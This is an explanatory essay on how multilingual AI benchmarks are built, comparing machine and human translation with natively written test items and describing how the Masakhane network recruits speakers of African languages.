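# Community partnerships for writing multilingual AI tests with native speakers

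## What it means to write an AI test in the speaker's own language

Researchers compare AI language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. A question together with its accepted answer is called an item. Many of the best-known benchmarks are in English. To test a model in Yoruba or Estonian, researchers have mostly translated an English benchmark. The alternative is for speakers of the language to write the questions, or at least check them. The groups that now organise this work include company-run open projects and volunteer research networks such as Masakhane, which works on African languages.

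### From items to a score

A typical item comes from *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018). The model receives two sentences, "You don't have to stay there" and "You can leave", and must label whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The accepted label is that the first implies the second. The model's score is the share of items on which it picks the accepted label, so random guessing would score about 33%.

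*Global PIQA* (2025) is a test of everyday common sense built by more than 350 researchers. Its basic item is a prompt with one right and one wrong solution, so guessing earns 50%. A chat model gets both solutions and names one, and a program compares the reply with the accepted answer. For models not trained to follow instructions, the researchers instead compute the probability that the model assigns to each solution, adjust it for length, and count the item as correct if the right solution scores higher.

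The main part of *Global PIQA* has 100 items per language. At about 90% accuracy, the standard error is three percentage points, so a two-point gap between two models in one language is weak evidence that one is better.

### Six routes into a language

Items reach a language by roughly six routes, and what separates them is mainly who decided what the question would be about.

The cheapest way to make a test in another language is machine translation, and a speaker of Estonian, for example, doesn't have to read the translated questions before a model answers them. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compares tests in five northern European languages and uses versions of MMLU translated by the program DeepL. These versions have 2,800 questions in most of the languages. MMLU is a large English multiple-choice test that students in the United States put together from online sources, on subjects from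 school geography to professional law.

Human translators are slower and more careful. For *IrokoBench*, Adelani, Ojo and colleagues (2024) recruited a coordinator for each language, who hired professional translators. The work on three English tests took about two months. Most translators worked from English, but those for Ewe, Lingala and Wolof worked from French. The team kept only five MMLU subjects, partly because African schools teach many of the others only in English or French, which makes technical questions very hard to translate into local languages.

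Native speakers can also correct a machine translation of a test. For one part of *Global PIQA*, two native English speakers wrote 109 questions, avoiding local customs as far as they could. Google's Gemini models translated the questions into 131 language varieties (a variety is a language, a dialect, or a form of a language in a particular script or country). Native speakers then corrected the translations, changing about 13% of the characters on average and far more in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language. Six questions had to be dropped, including one that depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, because at least 25 of the varieties use a single verb for both.

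Cultural adaptation changes a test's content as well as its words. *SEATauBench* (2026) tests AI agents on airline, retail and telecom tasks in five Southeast Asian languages. It contains 86 localised values across those three domains, and native speakers reviewed samples of the translated text.

Some test items already exist in the language and only need collecting. *Gold vs. Translation* compares its translated MMLU with sources that include a 668-question Danish citizenship test, Estonian exams and a Norwegian quiz collection. Such material has no English original, but its writers had pupils, applicants or quiz players in mind, not AI models, and a collection can cover only the subjects they chose to include.

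The remaining approach is writing from scratch, where a speaker composes each item directly in the language. Contributors wrote the other part of *Global PIQA* this way, in 136 language varieties. They chose their own topics and were encouraged to use local foods, customs and folklore. About 60% of the items are culturally specific, meaning that the answer or the wording depends on local life. But no two languages have the same questions, so scores are hard to compare across languages. A lower score in one may only mean that its contributors wrote harder items, which is why the benchmark also has a translated part.

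Writing an item differs from validating one, which means checking that an existing item is correct, natural and answerable. Native speakers validated every item in both parts of *Global PIQA*, but in the translated part they could only fix wording or report that a question did not work. They had no say in what the questions were about. So when a benchmark is described as verified by native speakers, someone else may have chosen the questions.

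### Who counts as a native speaker

Nearly every project in this field recruits "native speakers", but few define the term. Cheng, Burgess and colleagues (2021), in *The Problematic Concept of Native Speaker in Psycholinguistics*, found that researchers use it for at least three things: a person's history with the language, skill in it, and identity. Someone who grew up in the Netherlands with Dutch at home and at school is a native speaker in all three senses. One of the paper's example profiles is Amy, who moved from Hong Kong to Toronto at the age of two. Cantonese was her first language and she calls it her mother tongue, but she does not consider herself fluent and can read and write only a little. She might or might not respond to a project's advertisement for native speakers of Cantonese, depending on how she interpreted the term.

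Emigrants are also hard to classify. Grammon and Babel's *What does "Native speaker" mean, anyway?* describes some who rarely use their first language and begin to sound foreign in it. It also describes speakers of low-status dialects, who often hear that theirs is not a proper language. Such people may well not answer a call for native speakers. In a comment under the post, the linguist Mark Liberman partly agreed. He thought there is usually a clear difference between what lifelong speakers and most adult learners know about a language, but that the term "native speaker" becomes less useful once the discussion goes beyond simple things.

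Writing a test is also difficult because items are usually text and many fluent speakers do not write their language. *Oral to Web* (2026) covers 40 languages of Bangladesh that have almost no digital text, and it started from 107 hours of recorded and transcribed speech. In languages like these, a project may have to decide how to spell the language before anyone can write a question.

Cheng and colleagues advise researchers to drop the term "native speaker" and name the exact criterion they need. This is workable. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), for example, the researchers recruited people whose first and most-used language was English. For writing test items, sensible criteria might be that a person writes the language regularly and knows present-day life where people speak it. Current reporting falls far short of this. *Who Annotates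 in NLP?* (2026), a survey of papers in natural language processing (NLP, the study of language by computer), found that fewer than 35% of papers on social topics state whether the people who labelled the data were native speakers.

### Resource levels

Languages also differ enormously in how much digital material they have. The field usually describes these differences using six classes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, in which Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted about 2,500 languages. They based the classes on how many labelled datasets each language had in two large catalogues and how many Wikipedia pages it had, using the pages as a stand-in for unlabelled text.

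| Level | Joshi and colleagues' name | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
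| 5 | The Winners | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

The level measures how much data a language has, and the number of speakers can be a poor guide to that. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two official languages. One has 29 million native speakers and had 2 million Wikipedia articles, while the other has 18 million native speakers and had 5,500 articles.

"Low-resource", the looser everyday label, is much less useful. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a review of 150 papers, found limited agreement on what it means. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) counted 1,073 languages that researchers had described with this or a similar term, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion. Their index scores 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on six kinds of resource, including text collections, benchmarks and dictionaries, and nearly 74% of the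 languages score below 10. The older classes group together languages with quite different scores, but their order agrees with the index. Among the 1,882 languages in both lists, the median score rises from 7.7 at level 0 to about 95 at level 5. Other researchers classify languages by how much web text they have. *BYOL* (2026) defines a high-resource language as one with more than 100 billion words of web text, and an extreme-low-resource language as one with at most 5 million.

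### XNLI and TyDi QA

XNLI, the source of the item about leaving, set the pattern for translated tests. In 2018 the usual aim was to train a system on English data and see whether it could do the same task in other languages, and identical items suited that aim. Crowd workers wrote 7,500 sentence pairs in English, and other workers checked the labels. Professional translators then put the pairs into 14 more languages, working on the two sentences of each pair separately so that one wouldn't influence the translation of the other. The team copied the labels from the English.

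Conneau and colleagues said they chose translation because it kept the data as similar as possible across languages and let them use a pool of English-speaking workers they already trusted, instead of training a new one for each language. They also knew that a label might no longer fit after translation. In one Chinese item, "upright" had become "sitting upright", which turned an implication into a contradiction. To see how common this was, they had two bilingual annotators relabel 100 examples each in English and French. The annotators agreed with the accepted label 85% of the time in English and 83% in French. This is reassuring about French, but they did not repeat the check in the other 13 languages. They also concede that a translated corpus cannot capture cultural differences.

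Two years later, a team at Google collected 204,000 question-answer pairs in 11 languages for *TyDi QA* (Clark, Choi and colleagues, 2020) without translating anything. Each question writer saw the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question that they wanted answered and that the snippet did not answer. The question could be only loosely related to the snippet, so an opening about apples might lead to a question about what disease Steve Jobs died of. The team then ran a Google search for the question within that language's Wikipedia and took the top article, and annotators marked the answer if the article contained one.

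Writers who have not seen the answer cannot borrow its wording, so a system cannot succeed just by matching words. Writing directly in the language also avoids translationese, the unnatural phrasing that translation leaves behind, and brings in topics that an English question set would be unlikely to cover. One Bengali writer, for example, asked what sapodilla, a fruit, tastes like. But because the writers asked out of genuine curiosity, many questions had no answer in the article the search returned, from 46% to 82% depending on the language.

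TyDi QA did not replace the XNLI method. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) names Belebele, MMMLU and m-ArenaHard as widely used benchmarks that began as English text, and recommends pairing such tests with natively written ones.

### How much is translated now

The fullest count comes from *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, October 2026), which audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each benchmark's paper and recorded whether each dataset was translated, whether native speakers helped annotate it, and whether its content fitted the local culture. It gave a confidence rating and a supporting passage for each answer, and human reviewers then confirmed or corrected the entries.

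Because many benchmarks reuse the same datasets, the team counted each pairing of a dataset with a language once. Of these pairs, 56% are translated, 36% natively written and 8% partly adapted. Counting by dataset nearly reverses the proportions, with 53% of the 242 datasets original and 35% translated from English. The counts differ because one English test translated into 30 languages is a single dataset but 30 pairs. The count by pairs is more relevant to speakers who want to know what a model's score in their language is based on. The native share is lowest for the languages with the least data, at only about 20% of pairs at level 0 compared with about 40% at level 5.

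Uppadhyay and colleagues report that Sub-Saharan Africa has the highest share of natively written material of any region, and they credit datasets "created from scratch", including IrokoBench. But IrokoBench is a set of human translations, as Adelani and colleagues state in their abstract, and its questions came from English tests. The mistake is understandable, because many of IrokoBench's creators belong to Masakhane and its languages are African. If the counts use the same label, nearly 50 pairs, about 9% of the audit's 543 for the region, are wrongly counted as natively written. The overall share of translations would then be slightly higher than 56%, and Sub-Saharan Africa's lead in native writing would be smaller than reported.

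## What translation does to a test

One Icelandic version of ARC-Challenge, a test made from American school science questions, asks about a process that "Louis Guðmundsson" invented to reduce the bacteria in milk. The original question was about Louis Pasteur, but the AI model that translated it gave him an Icelandic surname. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) reviews the tests in use for Icelandic and reports this error and many others. It also mentions an ARC question about why Nevada gets so little rain. Even a perfect translation would still be about the climate of an American state, which Icelandic schools have little reason to teach. Material like this, carried over from the society where the test began, is called source-culture content. The third fault is translationese, wording that is correct but that nobody writing originally in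 Icelandic would use.

How much these faults matter depends on what someone wants to learn from the score. A developer choosing between two models only needs to know which is better. Someone comparing how well a model works in Icelandic and in Danish needs two equally hard tests. A school in Reykjavík considering the model needs to know how it handles what Icelandic pupils ask about.

### Plain errors

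Ingimundarson and colleagues sampled items from 12 tests prepared for two public leaderboards, one run by the Icelandic company Miðeind and the other by EuroEval, a project covering 18 European languages. Three of the researchers, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, labelled each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. WinoGrande, a common-sense test that people had translated and adapted to Iceland, had no severely flawed items in the sample. The machine translations did much worse, with the raters accepting fewer than 10% of the MMLU questions and none of the 250 items sampled from HellaSwag, another common-sense test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated ARC for both leaderboards, but only 20% of items were valid in EuroEval's version, compared with 55% in Miðeind's. One item in EuroEval's published file is just the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times, although the project's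 software has a filter for such items.

These percentages are rough because the raters knew which tests were machine translations, saw only 28 MMLU questions, and on some tests often disagreed about how serious an item's flaws were. They also did not check whether the flaws changed any model's ranking.

Suppose a fifth of the items on a four-option test are translated so badly that every model has to guess. A model that would have scored 90% on a clean version then scores 77%, and one that would have scored 70% scores 61%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the better model still scores higher. A developer could therefore still use the test to choose between the two models, but it would mislead anyone comparing languages, because the first model would seem 13 points worse in this language than in one with a clean translation.

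In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) compared models' scores on human translations and Google Translate translations of the same questions. All 11 models scored lower on the machine translations, by 2% to 34% of their score on the human ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed (the correlation was 0.97), but the apparent difficulty of some languages shifted by up to 12 points.

Human translation does not guarantee clean items either. Belebele is a reading test in 122 language varieties, and its makers say that experts translated it without machine help. In one Icelandic item, the answer options are places and the right answer is Turkey, but the option reads *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues take this as a sign that some translators used a machine. A model could still choose the right option by working back to the English word, so the item can reward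 knowledge of English in a test meant to measure Icelandic.

Belebele takes its passages from FLORES, a large set of English sentences that professional translators put into about 200 languages. The current version, FLORES+, is also a standard test of translation software. Its makers claimed a quality score above 90% for the translations. In *Languages Still Left Behind*, Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025) asked one native speaker of each of four languages to check 50 sentences. The Japanese speaker accepted 34, the Asante Twi speaker 27 and the South Azerbaijani speaker 12. The speaker of Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, accepted one.

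The South Azerbaijani result is less alarming than it looks, because most of the faults were in spelling and only one sentence had a critical error, one that destroys the sense. Jinghpaw had 13 such sentences. In one, "police asked protesters to move back onto the pavement because traffic was building up" became "people should organise the houses that were blocking the way". With a single judge per language, the difference between 27 and 34 means little, but a result of one acceptable sentence in 50 is hard to explain by a judge's strictness.

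The Jinghpaw case also shows how a flawed test can rank two models in the wrong order. Taguchi and colleagues further trained an existing translation model on Jinghpaw folk tales, dictionary examples and a filtered set of other sentence pairs. They scored it with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. After the extra training, its score for translating into English rose from 17.4 to 23.4 on a separate set of Jinghpaw dialogues, but fell from 12.8 to 6.9 on FLORES+. A developer who trusted FLORES+ would have rejected the model that was better at translating ordinary conversation. Bad translations may not be the only reason, because FLORES+ also contains much more technical and news-like text than the dialogues. Still, the calculation above assumed that errors lower every model's score equally, which will not always be true.

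### Translationese

Translationese could raise or lower a model's score. Traces of English in a Chinese sentence might help a model that learned mostly from English, or they might make the question harder to understand.

Translation can change a test without anyone intending it. XNLI's translators worked on the two sentences of each pair separately, and in 2020 Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre found that this left the translated sentences with fewer words in common than the English ones. That matters because a system can use shared words to guess whether one sentence implies the other. Translating everything together has its own risks. *Global PIQA* reports that when Gemini received a question along with its answer options, it sometimes corrected the options that were meant to be wrong. Gemini was therefore given each piece separately, and native speakers then had to repair mismatches in grammatical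 gender and in how numbers were written.

Many researchers suspect that translationese raises models' scores, an effect some call a "translation tax". Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, looked for it in the Chinese version of MMLU that OpenAI released in 2024. They tried several methods, most of which compare texts that differ in more than style. In one, they translated questions from this test and the Chinese Belebele back into English, then compared three GPT models' scores on these with their scores on the original English. Across both tests, scores were 2.2 percentage points lower on the back-translated questions (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 4.4). On the MMLU questions alone, the drop was 2.6 points, and the interval included zero. The interval for both tests together also included zero when the model whose replies were hardest to read was excluded. Translating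 twice also introduces errors of its own.

In their best-controlled experiment, an AI model rewrote 119 of the translated questions in more natural Chinese without changing their content, the options or the right answer. If translationese had been inflating the scores, the rewriting should have lowered them. Instead, the average for five models rose by 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1, so there may have been no effect. Two people checked 50 of the rewrites and agreed that 46 were sound. On those 46, the gain was 0.9 points.

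Lin and colleagues rely more on a difference between two groups of questions. Rewriting raised scores by about 10 points on the questions they had classed as full of translation residue and lowered them by 1.5 points on those they had classed as clean. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had sorted the questions by the models' own results. All three GPT models had answered the "high-residue" questions correctly in English, but at least one had got each of them wrong in Chinese. Models will do better on average when they retry questions they happened to get wrong, even without a rewrite. All three had answered the clean questions correctly in both languages, so their scores on those could only stay the same or fall.

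Formatting can matter as much as style. In an earlier run of this experiment, a bug printed each answer option's letter twice. The results seemed to show that rewriting affected American and Chinese models differently, but the difference disappeared when the team fixed the bug.

Translationese seems to be a minor problem for Chinese, at least when the questions are multiple-choice and carefully translated. The same may not be true of languages that machines translate badly, where unnatural wording is hard to tell apart from errors.

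### Source-culture content

Better translators can do little about content tied to the source culture. To measure its effect, Hupkes and Bogoychev had native speakers write 500 questions in each of 31 languages. The questions came from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language, and annotators removed topics well known around the world. They would keep a Swedish singer unknown outside Sweden but remove YouTube. The English questions went through the same process, so they lean towards things that mostly English speakers care about. Translators then put these questions into the other 30 languages.

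This made it possible to compare, in Swedish for example, scores on questions about Swedish life with scores on translated questions about the English-speaking world. For a single model in a single language, the two scores differed by as much as 22 points. Averaged over all the models, some languages' scores differed by up to 15 points, and the order of the languages from easiest to hardest changed noticeably (the correlation was 0.78). Some languages looked harder on the translated questions and others looked easier, so researchers can't apply a fixed correction. The ranking of the models stayed the same. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the best answered only 34% of the local questions correctly. Newer models may know more local facts.

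The same data show that translating a question can change the score even when its subject stays the same. Most of the models did worse on the local questions when they were translated into English, and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost about six points. Models may retrieve facts about a Bengali radio station more easily when the question is in Bengali.

Vocabulary can carry the source culture too. The Jinghpaw speaker who checked FLORES+ noted that the language has no accepted term for a pit stop in motor racing, and no native word for spring because the region where people speak it does not have four seasons. According to the speaker who worked on *Global PIQA*, the Nigerian language Urhobo has words for only three colours, so the words for blue and yellow had to be borrowed.

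### Melting and dissolving sugar

The sugar question from *Global PIQA* is a purer case of the same difficulty. English speakers say sugar melts in a hot pan and dissolves in tea, but speakers of at least 25 of the 131 language varieties use one verb for both.

A question of this type might ask what happens to sugar when someone stirs it into hot tea. Like every question in the translated part, it would have four options, including the right answer, "it dissolves", and a wrong one, "it melts". In a language that uses one verb for both, a faithful translation makes these two options identical, but only one is marked right. A model that understands the language perfectly can rule out the other two options but has to guess between these. Its expected score on the item drops from 100% to 50%, which lowers its total by about half a point on a test of roughly 100 questions. Its English score is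 unaffected. The item would therefore make every competent model look slightly worse in 25 varieties, for a reason unrelated to the models.

A Chinese or Icelandic reader of a bad translation can point to the word that should change, but here the translator has made no mistake and there is no better word. A translator could spell out the difference between melting and dissolving with phrases like "turns to liquid from the heat" and "mixes into the water". But readers of the translation would then get a hint that English speakers don't, so the questions would no longer be the same.

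The researchers dropped the item from every language, including English, where it worked well. This kept the sets identical, which is the purpose of the translated part. The one exception is Ekpeye, which has no terms for north, south, east and west. Two questions about directions are missing from its set only, so it has 101 questions instead of 103. Dropping them everywhere would have removed two questions from 130 other languages because of a gap in one. The more languages a translated test covers, the more questions have to be dropped, leaving only those that can be expressed in all of them.

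### Can a translation stand in for a native test?

The most thorough attempt to answer this is *Gold vs. Translation*, which paired machine-translated MMLU with seven sets of native questions and gave both to 29 models. The researchers first checked whether each native test ranks the models in the same order as the translated test. They used Kendall's tau, which is based on whether both tests put the same model ahead in every possible pair. Tau is 1 if the tests agree on every pair, 0 if they agree on half, and −1 if they agree on none. The 29 models form 406 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.89 means the tests disagree on about 22 pairs, and a tau of 0.51 means they disagree on about 100.

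Agreement on the order can be misleading, though, because strong models do well on almost any test. So the researchers also predicted each model's native score from its size and its Belebele score in the same language, which they used as a measure of general language skill. They then added the translated MMLU score and measured how much more of the variation in native scores the prediction explained. This increase is called delta R squared (ΔR²). A value of 0.128 means the translated test explained an extra 12.8% of the variation.

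| Native questions | Language | Tau | ΔR² | Evidence that the translated test adds information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University entrance and medical licensing exams (Skolprov) | Swedish | 0.89 | 0.128 | Robust |
| School exams | Estonian | 0.88 | 0.024 | Robust |
| Exam questions from INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 0.87 | 0.076 | Robust |
| Quizzes from the public broadcaster | Norwegian | 0.85 | 0.041 | Robust |
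| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 0.82 | 0.009 | Marginal |
| Exam questions from INCLUDE | Estonian | 0.72 | 0.059 | Marginal |
| Facts about Sweden (SwedishFacts) | Swedish | 0.51 | 0.035 | None found |

INCLUDE is a collection of exam questions in 44 languages, gathered from local sources rather than translated. "Robust" means, among other things, that the result held when the researchers left out any one of the 17 model families.

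The size of ΔR² depends on how much variation was left to explain. For the Estonian school exams, model size and Belebele already accounted for 95.4% of the variation, so the extra 2.4 percentage points were about half of the remainder. SwedishFacts has a larger ΔR², but so much variation remained unexplained that the increase could easily be chance (p = 0.24). That p-value implies that all three predictors together explained only about 40% of the variation between models.

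The two Swedish rows are the most useful comparison in the table. Both rows use the same translated MMLU and the same 29 models, so translation quality can't explain why tau is 0.89 in one case and 0.51 in the other. The entrance exams cover much of the same ground as MMLU, while SwedishFacts covers Swedish people and events. But SwedishFacts is also the only one of the seven in which models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list, so the effects of answer format and subject matter can't be separated in this study.

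In the Danish row, the citizenship questions are multiple choice and about 95% of them depend on local knowledge. They still rank models much as translated MMLU does (tau of 0.82), but the translated score adds almost no information once model size and language skill are known. Most of the agreement probably arises because generally strong models do well on both tests. The Norwegian quiz also has plenty of local content, yet translated MMLU does add information there, so the share of local questions alone doesn't explain when a translated score is informative.

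These results come from five northern European languages and one translation program, DeepL. Translated tests would probably be poorer substitutes in languages such as Jinghpaw, where machine translation is worse.

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024), in *Global MMLU*, studied source-culture content within MMLU by labelling questions according to whether they need cultural or regional knowledge. About 28% of the labelled questions do, and the team found that model rankings shift on them. In *Gold vs. Translation* the shift was small. The rankings on the two kinds of MMLU question agreed with a tau of 0.91 to 0.94, or 12 to 18 reversed pairs out of 406. A small shift is to be expected if most of the culturally sensitive questions in MMLU concern the United States and other well-documented places. Splitting up an American test does not reveal that a model's grasp of American law is a poor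 guide to what it knows about Danish law.

### Agreement with people

Matching a native test counts in a translated test's favor only if the native test is good. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared test results with human judgments of the models. For Chinese, scores on CMMLU, a counterpart of MMLU made for China, correlated with those judgments at 0.68, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated equivalents.

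Supporters of native tests often cite these figures, but other results in the same paper suggest that a test's subject matters at least as much as whether it was translated. ARC and a set of maths problems, both translated from English, had correlations of 0.70 to 0.85 with human judgments across several languages, at least as high as the native Chinese test. XQuAD, a translated reading test, had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.30. Science and arithmetic questions seem to translate well, and scores on them also seem to track whatever people notice when they judge a model. The evidence for an advantage from local content comes from only three tests in one language.

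The Chinese experiments by Lin and colleagues suggest how a translated test could mislead. On translated MMLU, GPT-4o scored 78%, ahead of two Chinese models, DeepSeek at 77% and Qwen at 73%. On the Chinese exam questions from INCLUDE, GPT-4o again scored 78%, but the two Chinese models rose to about 85%. A third Chinese model, GLM-4.5, did slightly worse on the native questions. The two sets of questions differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation, and the translated sample had only 228 questions. Still, a Chinese company choosing between GPT-4o and Qwen would have reached opposite conclusions from the two tests, and the native questions look closer to what its customers would ask.

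### The case for translated tests

A translated test has the same questions in every language, unlike tests written natively in each one. On the translated part of *Global PIQA*, Google's Gemma 4 31B averaged 88% in European languages and 61% in Sub-Saharan African languages. Because the questions are the same and native speakers corrected every translation, this gap is good evidence that the model handles the African languages worse.

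Translated questions also make the native ones easier to interpret. In Lingala, the best model answered 92% of the translated questions correctly and 72% of the native ones. In Plateau Malagasy, the figures were 95% and 76%. These figures understate the drop, because the native questions have two options instead of four and are easier to guess. The models evidently handle both languages well enough to reason about everyday objects, so they probably lack local knowledge. The native scores alone would not have shown whether the language or the culture was the obstacle.

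Translating a test also costs less than writing new questions in each language. For their local questions, Hupkes and Bogoychev ran a pilot of 50 questions in each of 31 languages before commissioning the rest. Staff from a second company reviewed every question, and two more people answered it to make sure the accepted answer was right. With a translated test, most of that work happens once, in English, and each new language needs only a translation and someone to check it. For shared school subjects, translation may sacrifice little accuracy. The five best models on translated MMLU were also the five best on the Swedish entrance exams, the Estonian school exams and the Lithuanian exam questions.

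Doing without the test would be even cheaper. In *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation*, Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had 14 models translate sentences out of English and scored the translations automatically. They found that the languages a model translated well were mostly also those in which it did well on nine existing tests. For Phi-4, a mid-sized model that they use as their main example, the median correlation was 0.91 with the best scoring method. They do not argue that translated tests can replace native ones, although the title is easy to misread that way.

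This could be very useful for the thousands of languages that have no test. But most of the nine tests are translations from English, and some are machine translations. INCLUDE, whose questions come from local exams, was the hardest to predict, with a median correlation of 0.62. This fits the Swedish results, where the translated test failed to capture knowledge of a particular place. The method also needs good reference translations, and one of its main sources is FLORES, the collection in which a Jinghpaw speaker accepted one sentence out of 50. Because the correlations compare languages within a single model, they can show where Phi-4 is weak but not whether another model would be better. Issaka and colleagues describe their method as a "screening layer" for deciding where proper tests are most needed, and it seems reasonable for that purpose.

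### When a translation is enough

A translated test is good enough for choosing between models on subjects that schools teach in much the same way everywhere, such as mathematics and most of science. Even a fair number of errors won't spoil the comparison if they affect all the models about equally. Someone still has to read a sample of the items to find out whether 5% or 95% of them are broken. The Icelandic HellaSwag was already in a public collection when three Icelanders read a sample of 250 items and found none they would accept.

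Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated data may suit comparisons between models but is less suitable for deciding which languages need more work. That is right for translations of ordinary English tests, where the error rate and how foreign the content is both vary by language. It is too pessimistic when a test's writers avoided local content from the start and speakers of every language corrected the translations. Such a test can show that a model is weak in Idoma or Urhobo, but not whether it knows anything about the lives of the people who speak them.

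Questions that test knowledge of a country, including its laws, institutions and public figures, have to come from that country. Translating MMLU into Swedish, however well, does not add facts about Sweden. Native questions may also be less exposed to contamination, since models may have seen the English originals of a translated test during training.

Where machine translation is poor, translating a test saves less work than it appears to. Someone would have to rewrite nearly every sentence of a test machine-translated into Jinghpaw, and a person who can do that can also write new questions. Either way, the project has to find speakers willing to do the work.

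## How Masakhane recruits speakers of African languages

Masakhane recruits speakers by inviting volunteers and letting them decide what to work on. The network began in 2019, and its name means "we build together" in isiZulu. A Luganda speaker, for example, can propose a project or join one, help make the data, train a model on it and publish the results as a co-author. A company that needed data in Luganda would normally write a specification and hire people to fulfil it.

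Masakhane was a response to a shortage of researchers as well as data. In 2018, only five of the 2,695 author affiliations at the five main NLP conferences were African. Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) cite this figure in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* and argue that African languages lack data partly because so few of their speakers do NLP research.

### Who a language project needs

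Masakhane's paper is about machine translation, but most of its argument also applies to writing tests. The paper divides the work into roles. Content creators write texts in the language, and translators translate them. Curators choose what goes into a dataset. Engineers, whom the paper calls language technologists, train models on the data, and evaluators judge what the models produce. A project also needs stakeholders, the speakers who would use the result and whose demand gives everyone else a reason to do the work.

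For English and French, people fill all these roles. Existing translations made it possible to build translation software, which led to more translation and so to more data. In many African languages this cycle has hardly started. Some writers have no suitable keyboard. There is little to read online, so few people look for texts in these languages, and writers have little reason to produce more. Much of the existing translated text is in one collection, JW300, which was written for missionary purposes. Curators from elsewhere often can't find better sources or tell when a translation is wrong. Evaluators fall back on automatic scores because they don't speak the language and don't know anyone who does.

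The standard remedy is crowdsourcing, or paying many people online for small tasks. Nekoto and colleagues judged it unworkable for African languages at the time. They also objected that crowdsourcing uses speakers only as a source of data, so the people who know the language never talk to the people who build the models. They wanted speakers to take part in everything, including choosing the problem.

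### Joining without a qualification

Masakhane first recruited at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school, and at meetups and universities. Later recruits came through Twitter, conference workshops, press coverage and the network's own papers. Because relatively few people in Sub-Saharan Africa go to university, Masakhane asked for no qualifications. It did not assign roles either. Someone might join hoping to translate teaching materials, learn to train a model, and then tell the translators what kind of text the model still needed.

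Members met in a weekly video call and worked together on Slack and GitHub. They voted on the agendas and published notes of each meeting, so anyone could miss a few weeks and catch up. To produce more engineers, the network shared tutorials as notebooks, documents containing code that a reader can run and change. The notebooks ran on Google's computers through a web browser, so a newcomer could train a translation model without owning a powerful machine. Experienced researchers from abroad could also join, and they mentored African members, who in turn taught them about the languages.

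Some of the most useful results came from introducing people to each other. The South African parliament publishes material in several of the country's languages, but internal tools made it hard to access. A translator at the parliament met an engineer through Masakhane, and together they turned the material into usable data. In Namibia, a member held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. An outside curator would have struggled to find either source.

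### The first year's results

Within a year Masakhane had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries. In a voluntary survey, 86.5% of respondents said the community had helped them find mentors or collaborators, though people who had stopped participating were probably less likely to answer.

The members published 45 benchmarks covering more than 30 African languages. In this paper, a benchmark is a trained translation model with a published score for others to beat. The 32 contributors each picked the languages they cared about, and 16 of those languages were at level 0 on the scale by Joshi and colleagues. Speakers had not yet written the tests themselves, so the test sentences came from existing translations, mostly in JW300.

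The human evaluation covered nine languages, a little under a third of the total. Eleven volunteers corrected 707 machine translations in ten days, often asking family or friends for the best wording. The texts were a COVID-19 survey and TED talks, and the score measured how close the model's output was to the corrected version. Most of the models scored higher on the religious test sentences from JW300 than on these texts. For Fon, a West African language, the BLEU score was 31 on JW300 but only 15 on the COVID-19 survey.

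Igbo and Yoruba had almost the same amount of training data and similar scores on JW300, yet on the survey Igbo scored 12 and Yoruba 86. Nekoto and colleagues attribute this to Igbo's many dialects, since the model mixed them and the evaluator had to settle on one. The evaluators may also have differed in strictness. Only Hausa had two evaluators, and a score of 86 means that the Yoruba evaluator changed very little. On the TED talks the gap was much smaller, at 34 to 49. The study was small, but for many of these languages it was the first time a person had evaluated a translation system.

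### MasakhaNER, from coordinators to release

Masakhane's members then began making larger datasets of their own. *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset in ten languages for named entity recognition, the task of finding names and dates in a text. For example, in the sentence "The Emir of Kano turbaned Zhang who has spent 18 years in Nigeria", an annotator marks Zhang as a person, Kano and Nigeria as places, and the 18 years as a date. Between two and six volunteers worked on each language. They were not paid, but all became authors of the paper.

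For *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022), the network had a grant and could pay annotators $10 an hour. The new version covered 20 languages, still chosen partly by which ones had volunteers. The organisers recruited a coordinator for each language and trained the coordinators in two online workshops. Each coordinator annotated 100 English sentences as practice, and the organisers checked the annotations. Each coordinator then trained three native speakers whom the project had found through African AI communities.

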